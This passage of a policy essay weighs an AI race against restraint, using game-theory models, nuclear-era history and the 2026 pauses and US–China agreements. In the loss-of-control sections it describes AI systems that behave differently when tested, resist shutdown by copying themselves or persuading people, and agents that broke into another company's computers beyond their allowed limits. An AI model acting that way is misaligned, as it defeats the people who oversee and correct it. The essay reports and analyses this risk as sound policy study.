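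Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can copy American models, the United States pays for research that China gets almost free. If better security stops them, China loses its cheapest way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few guarded sites, as Aschenbrenner expects, would also make an attack easier, because there would be fewer targets to destroy.

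Fear of American nuclear retaliation might still stop China from attacking. Katzke and Futerman respond that China's leaders might expect a limited attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike, to stay limited. They also cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly used military force. But no one dies when players in a war game start a war, and the United States let both the Soviet Union and China build the bomb. Katzke and Futerman show that the risk of war is real, but not that it is large.

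### Why a decisive weapon is harder to control

A superintelligence strong enough to defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Anyone who says it would be militarily decisive therefore has to accept that losing control of it would be a catastrophe even for the country that won the race.

The assumption also makes loss of control more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to overpower today's armies and every other advanced AI system that existed when it appeared. That probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, perhaps because AI systems have begun to design better ones. Safety methods that worked on last month's system might fail on one a hundred times more capable, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. A race also gives governments a reason to move people and computers from safety research to making the system stronger.

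A country that pulled ahead gradually would have time to test each system, but its rivals would also have time to catch up or interfere. Aschenbrenner has a better defense of racing, which is to use AI systems for safety research too, so that it speeds up along with everything else. This might work, but researchers would have to trust safety advice from systems they had not yet learned to control.

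### Power at home

Americans who want to win the race usually say that a Chinese superintelligence would spread dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman agree that this would be terrible, but point out that an American one could end democracy in the United States. A superintelligence that lets one state dominate all the others would also let the few people who control it dominate their own country.

Nuclear weapons never created this problem, because a president can't govern a city by threatening to bomb it. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. AI systems that replaced them might never refuse. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any superintelligence to obey constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and a secret crash programme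 would leave the public little time to discuss what those principles should be.

The original Manhattan Project is a warning about secrecy. Harry Truman learned the project's purpose only after he became president, though he had been vice president for almost three months. Congress had funded it with very little idea of what the money was for.

Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". He argues that a government project would at least answer to an elected president, Congress and the courts, whereas the likely alternative is a company whose chief executive answers to almost nobody. He is right that leaving superintelligence to companies could concentrate power just as badly. But his solution works only if Congress and the courts can still restrain a president who controls superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator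 at home.

Haste is only one source of the danger. Even a slow, safe international project would have to decide who gave the orders, though it would have more time to do so.

### Why the payoffs make a trust dilemma

Having described these dangers, Katzke and Futerman rank the possible outcomes for each state:

mutual restraint (10) > racing alone (2) > mutual racing (1) > holding back alone (0)

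Mutual restraint comes first, which makes this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be at the top of the list.

The exact numbers are only illustrations, but the argument depends on the claim that a state would rather live in a world without superintelligence than be the only one to have it. This follows if the state cares only about survival. Such a state survives if nobody builds superintelligence, but if it builds alone, it survives only if it keeps control of the system and avoids war. Winning therefore brings some danger and nothing the state values, so even a small danger makes restraint better.

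Governments and companies in the race want more than survival. The White House wants "global dominance" in AI, and companies expect enormous profits and new medicines. A state that values winning for its own sake may accept some danger to get it. Katzke and Futerman make a strong case that a race defeats itself for a state that races out of fear, but one that also wants the gains might reasonably disagree. Whether racing makes sense for that state depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control.

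### How the chance of losing control changes the game

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosophy teacher's essay, can be used to work this out. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system prevents any later one from taking over. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a country, losing to a rival that controls its AI is worth −10, and a loss of control by either country is worth −90. If neither builds, each gets 0.

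A country that builds alone gains 10 if it keeps control and loses 90 if it doesn't. With a 5% chance of losing control, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. With a 20% chance, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, or −10. The table shows all four outcomes for one country.

| Outcome | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
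| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

When the estimated danger is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both end up with −4.5, when they would have had 0 if both had held back. At 20% the game is a trust dilemma, because a country does better to hold back if its rival does. The game changes at 10%, where building alone has a payoff of 0, the same as when both hold back. The countries' power and hostility are the same in all three cases.

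The teacher is right that how bad it would be to lose to a rival does not affect where this change comes, but it does affect how much the countries have to trust each other. With the 20% figures, holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 44% likely to hold back too. If the payoff for losing to the rival is −40 instead of −10, that threshold rises to 67%. So people who fear Chinese domination can accept that the race is a trust dilemma and still say they don't trust China enough to hold back.

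Readers of the essay also objected that a leader's payoffs may differ from the country's. An elderly president who hopes AI will cure ageing might think winning is worth a risk that younger citizens would not accept. Someone who expects a victorious AI to build a wonderful civilisation across the galaxy might value winning even more than avoiding extinction. Governments don't usually reason this way, but a few founders of AI companies might.

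### Other models of the decision to race

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which two countries choose to be careful or hasty, assumes that one of them is certain to build AGI. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and c the loss both countries expect if either is hasty. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

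(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and mutual care is stable if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by being hasty when its rival is careful.

Cooperation in this model is much less demanding than in *The Manhattan Trap*, because both countries keep building AGI but stop cutting corners. Governments might find this easier to accept, but it would not help if even a careful project were likely to lose control.

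The RAND report also considers countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let C be what a country earns in a round when both are careful, and F what it earns by being hasty alone. If each country sticks to one approach, mutual care is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

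Suppose that being hasty alone is worth 2 and the expected shared loss is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive this round, being careful has to be worth only about 0.11 more per round to keep both countries careful. If the chance is 50%, being careful has to be worth 1 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early, but politicians usually find a danger easier to believe in when it is close.

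Roussel and colleagues, in a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, study a choice between racing and pausing completely. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a country which wins by racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe. They set the value of winning safely at 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

When the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot, their formulas give these results:

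| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, even without trust |

A mutual pause becomes possible once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold is not high if the catastrophe could be human extinction. Above 8.9 times, neither country would race even if it knew the other was racing. *The Manhattan Trap* leaves out this last case because, under its payoffs, a state always races if its rival does.

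The result changes when one country is ahead. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause when C is above about 0.4. The country behind will join only when C is above about 2.8, because it hopes to catch up by racing while the leader pauses. This weakens the case for the United States building a large lead before negotiating, since in this model a larger lead makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

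Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But governments can also become less worried. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and much of the paper's evidence dates from before then.

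### A winner who may not control the prize

Nuclear weapons could destroy the country that owned them by provoking retaliation, or kill its citizens by accident, but they had no plans of their own. In 1945 the United States knew that, however the bomb changed world politics, Americans would decide whether to drop it.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has called the AI contest a "Trojan horse race". The wooden horse that the Trojans took for a trophy had Greek soldiers hiding inside, so if two cities had raced to drag it through their gates, the faster one would have fallen first. Grace had earlier compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but each is tempted to run in case someone else does, and one runner can drown everyone.

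Rendall and colleagues make the same point in the language of international relations. A state that won a decisive advantage could rule a world that currently has no ruler. If the state lost control of its superintelligence, the AI would rule instead.

They explain several ways this could happen. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, but this teaches a system what earns the reward, which may not be what the developers want. Many goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI had intended to be contained.

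A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Having more resources and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal, so it might take what humans need and resist their attempts to stop it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that its owners could simply switch it off, because it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to protect it. It might even exploit the rivalry between states by offering itself to a weaker government in exchange for help.

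Experts disagree about how likely these possibilities are. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though not all of them were thinking of superintelligence. A review of the evidence that year concluded that it was hard to be very confident about whether such AI would threaten human survival.

The atomic bomb offers one partial precedent. In 1942 physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In the novelist Pearl Buck's account of their conversation, the greatest risk he would accept was about three in a million. Some of the people building AI have continued despite putting the chance of disaster at 10%.

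The physicists, though, understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate that the fire would go out, and the first test proved them right. Researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence. An early system that behaves well might mean that they have solved the problem, or only that the system is still too weak to misbehave successfully. Rendall and colleagues worry that a few such successes could make everyone complacent.

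Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes this worse by reducing the time for safety research. They also doubted that the winner could dominate everyone else. If they are right on both counts, a race increases the danger, and the winner gains less than supporters of the race expect.

### The best answers for racing

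The simplest reply is that loss of control is unlikely, or that engineers will solve the problem as they go. If the true chance is 1%, the example above is a prisoner's dilemma unless the catastrophe is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. People who work with AI every day have seen it become much more useful without taking over, and they can reasonably distrust predictions about systems nobody has built.

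But few of the people leading the race publicly put the danger that low. According to the longer version of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said the risk is "not zero". A supporter of racing who accepts those estimates needs a different argument.

The best argument for a careful country to race is that its rival is careless, since this argument appeals to the safety of the whole world. Suppose that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, with a 30% chance of losing control of it, and that an American project would have a 10% chance. The world faces a 30% risk if the Americans hold back, but only 20%, the average of the two, if they race and have an even chance of winning.

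This calculation depends on both projects staying as safe as they would be without a race. If the hurry adds ten percentage points to each project's risk, the average rises to 30% and the benefit disappears. The argument also depends on the Americans being more careful, but Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Finally, it depends on China building one even if the United States doesn't race, and the evidence so far does not establish that it would.

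Governments could also make a careless rival safer by sharing what they learn about safety. Each has a reason to, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American safety project could share its findings in a similar way without a treaty. But some safety research would also help a rival build stronger systems, so governments would have to choose what to share.

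Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, is more optimistic about speed. In the Perry World House collection, she argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Better analysis might, for example, help leaders avoid wars that begin with a misjudgement. But the dangerous period before anyone has AGI could still cause such a misjudgement.

Aschenbrenner's answer, that nobody can enforce restraint, is the hardest to dismiss. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a similar complaint about proposals to ban superintelligence. He points to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

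Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma no informed state would want to break a treaty, and that fear of war might be enough to restrain one that did. The first argument depends on every future leader seeing the danger the same way. The second relies on the same threat of war that they gave as a reason not to race. A treaty backed by that threat could still be safer than a race if inspections gave each side good reason to believe the other was complying, though some fear of attack would remain.

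An agreement between the United States and China also wouldn't bind everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects now have far too little computing power to matter. If better algorithms eventually let them work on ordinary hardware, the agreement would only gain time.

Even a government convinced by these answers would have a reason not to announce a Manhattan Project for AGI. The original was secret, and its leaders hoped Germany would not hear of it. The Commission's version would begin with a public vote in Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing". If China's leaders were undecided about racing, that vote could convince them that they had no choice but to race.

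## The hotline and test ban of 1963 and the attempts to slow AI in 2026

The first agreements to restrain the nuclear race, a hotline and a test ban, came in 1963, months after the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Cuba. In 2026 AI developers had a smaller scare with their systems. Companies paused some of their work, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a communications channel of their own.

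### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviets were building in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The Americans did not know that the Soviets already had nuclear warheads on the island, including short-range ones for use against an invading army.

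The two leaders had no quick way to talk. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his coded reports to a telegraph company's messenger, who came by bicycle. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter offering to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and it took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Before Kennedy could answer, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The same day, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake.

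When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October 1962 to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he had his reply read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take the American missiles out of Turkey.

### What the superpowers agreed in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters, not red telephones, so leaders could read a written message and think before replying. The agreement did not limit any weapons, but the line proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were only going to investigate.

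The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August, dealt mainly with fallout. Open-air tests had spread radioactive material around the world, and parents were worried about it getting into milk. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests.

The treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to verify. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake from a distance, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviets offered two or three visits a year, but the Americans would not go below seven. The negotiators therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

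The treaty did its main job. American and Soviet fallout largely stopped, but the arms race did not.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests up to the end of 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Nuclear tests from 1963 onwards | 730 | 494 |
| Warheads in 1963 | About 28,000 | About 4,000 |
| Largest number of warheads | About 31,000 (1967) | About 40,000 (1986) |

The United States averaged about 17 tests a year before 1963 and 24 a year from then until its last test in 1992. This was partly because Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support for the test ban. France and China refused to sign it, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

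### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Over the next two months OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. The pauses followed several incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, sometimes breaking into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

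OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stop running them with tools such as web browsers. It set no end date. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

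The August pauses were too short to set the companies back much. If a company's models double in capability every four months, stopping all work for two weeks would leave them about 8% less capable than they would otherwise have been, and OpenAI stopped only some of its work. An open-ended pause on the best models is a much bigger sacrifice, although a company that has just lost control of its agents also has selfish reasons to stop.

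### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public. He accused his employer and its competitors of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

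1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. The second is harder because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American competition law. Companies would probably need the government's permission.

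Amodei also limited how far companies should slow down. He wrote that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the safety risks that American companies avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey its owners. This is a little unfair, because the passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard's request for specifics is more reasonable, because a Chinese lead in hacking American weapons, with no American defence against it, would be a serious danger, but a slightly better score on a general test would not.

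Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already said in January that he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

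Those answers committed the companies to very little. Only Altman made a new promise, and it covered who monitors the work, not how fast it proceeds. Almost anyone could accept Hassabis's condition, since Google would have to do nothing until everyone else had agreed.

### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media likewise accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

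On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these would limit how fast a company develops AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

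The auditors could still help, because outsiders who see a company's work can find dangers that its own staff have got used to, as NASA's staff had got used to pure oxygen. But a company can choose an undemanding auditor, and nobody has to act on what the auditor finds.

### The September agreement between the United States and China

While the companies argued, their governments were preparing for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

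At the summit, both governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they confirmed both agreements in writing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nobody needed to define a nuclear crisis in 1963, but an AI incident could be anything from a chatbot giving dangerous advice to thousands of agents attacking a power grid.

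A channel would be most useful if an AI system attacked something in the other country without orders. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack, much as Johnson explained his planes in 1967. This would help only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing would have reason to doubt it, since governments already deny cyberattacks they ordered and could easily blame an AI's mistake instead.

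The American side also set a limit on the dialogue, which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the Chinese account of Xi's talks with Trump, however, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

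The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints that wording beside Bessent's. The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report.

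Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" |
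| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | The official text calls it "AI" |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must take part, says Bessent | AI in general must stay under human control |
| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders favour a minimum, says Trump | Prevent security risks from AI |

Only the first two rows are agreements that both governments have confirmed in the same terms, apart from one preposition.

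Even on Bessent's account, the military promise is hard to interpret. Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on an AI's recommendations if nobody set clear limits. A person given ten seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision but has little time to check the recommendation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

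The idea is also older than the Shenzhen meeting. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but at least both governments stated the 2024 promise publicly.

### Competition during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent saw no conflict between the chip limits and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

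In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Jagran, 2026). Xi wanted more international cooperation. He had told a conference in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Surprisingly, the United States is refusing rules even though it is ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is more willing to pause than the country behind, because it has less to gain by taking risks. But the model assumes that both countries see the same danger, and Trump says he sees little. Xi was not offering to stop anything. China can call for worldwide cooperation while its companies try to catch up, and rules that spread American technology more widely would help them.

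China takes the opposite position on nuclear weapons, where it is also behind. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on the same day and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. China still refuses talks on a three-way treaty. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. A freeze at those levels would make China's inferiority permanent, and the same concern is a reason to expect China to resist a freeze on AI.

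### After Shenzhen

Military officials made more visible progress than the AI negotiators. American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2–3 November and met in Shanghai later that month to talk about avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, according to the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two sides still had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

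On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and he called for AI researchers to change course. Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Meta had said two months earlier that the industry had no need to slow down. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, used his essay to call for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

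Trump and Xi had a fourth meeting planned for the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but on 4 December he told reporters only that China and Russia would be represented in some way (Myportal, *Τραμπ*, 2026). Even if Xi attends, AI may not get much attention. The two governments still had to settle their tariff cuts, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The United States, as host, had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

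### How the two years compare

The agreements of 1963 were narrow, but people could tell whether the superpowers were keeping them. Most of the promises made in 2026 are harder to check.

| | What it covers | What it leaves free | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Urgent messages between leaders | All weapons | Regular test messages |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and all weapons production | Each side uses its own aircraft, satellites and sensors |
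| Company pauses, 2026 | Some training and use of the best models | Everything else, and every other company | The company's own reports |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Controls and audits inside six companies | The pace of development | An outside auditor, but no legal penalty |
| US–China channel, 2026 | Messages about AI incidents | All AI development | Nothing public |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, on the American account | All AI development | Nothing public |

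The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a closer precedent for the company pauses than the test ban. That November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty to bind them. France had not joined, and it tested its first bomb in 1960. In August 1961, after almost three years, the Soviets announced that they would resume, and the busiest period of testing ever followed. The Soviets exploded 59 devices by the end of the year, and the United States responded with 96 tests in 1962.

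The 1958 pause was mutual, but in 2026 each company stopped for its own reasons, and there is little sign that one company's pause slowed the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, soon after OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause. This evidence is limited because a company that releases a model in September did most of the work months earlier. If OpenAI's pause made Google more cautious, the effect would show up in later releases. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with.

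Governments would find it easier to copy the way the negotiators of 1963 chose what to ban than to copy the test ban itself. The negotiators started from what they could detect and banned that. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on very large training runs in known data centres, as in several of the proposed treaties. No government agreed to anything like it in 2026.

### Do small agreements help?

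Supporters of small agreements say that such agreements build trust. Officials who have handled a minor incident together know whom to call in a serious one. Some analysts told CBS News that the September summit mattered for this reason, although it brought no major breakthrough. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limited missile defences in 1972. The test ban may have made these agreements easier by showing that a treaty with the other side could work, but the fear left over from the Cuban missile crisis could have produced all of them without it.

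How much trust an agreement creates depends on what it costs to sign. Suppose that American officials see a 30% chance that China would honour a limit on superintelligence. A China that would honour it has a 95% chance of agreeing to an incident channel, and a China that would cheat has a 90% chance, since the channel costs it nothing. After China agrees, the Americans should raise their estimate only to 31%:

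(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Now suppose that China accepts inspections of its largest data centres, and that an honest China would do so 80% of the time and a cheating one 10%. The same calculation gives a 77% probability that China is honest. Agreeing to inspections is good evidence even before any inspector visits, because a cheat would usually refuse. China could draw the same conclusions about the United States.

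The trust may also be temporary. A *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika, reports that many Chinese foreign policy specialists remain pessimistic. They expect American hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not before, and China wants to lock in as many gains as it can in the meantime. The agreements could still have value after that. China hopes future American leaders will want to keep the arrangements that work, and they might keep an incident channel.

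The opposite view is that small agreements make a race easier to tolerate. Before 1963, fallout was the part of the arms race that ordinary people could see and fear. The test ban removed it while the number of warheads kept growing, and the historian Paul Boyer has described how American protest against nuclear weapons then faded for more than a decade. Similarly, voters who hear that companies have auditors and that humans will control military AI may conclude that someone has dealt with the problem. The promise of human control over military AI could be especially misleading, because a laboratory could keep it and still lose control of a superintelligence that was not built for military use.

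The risk that a hotline would make people complacent doesn't justify refusing one, though it is a reason to ask for more. Without the test ban, children would have gone on absorbing fallout, and it is far from certain that their parents' anger would have stopped the missile buildup. A hotline that prevented one war over a runaway AI system would be worth having despite the complacency.

Small agreements may take too long to grow into large ones. The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union were already deploying or developing missiles with multiple warheads. If superintelligence arrives within the three to five years that Segal reports, the United States and China would have to move from talking about incidents to limiting development about twice as fast as the superpowers did after the Cuban missile crisis.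 They would also be limiting a technology that is harder to inspect.
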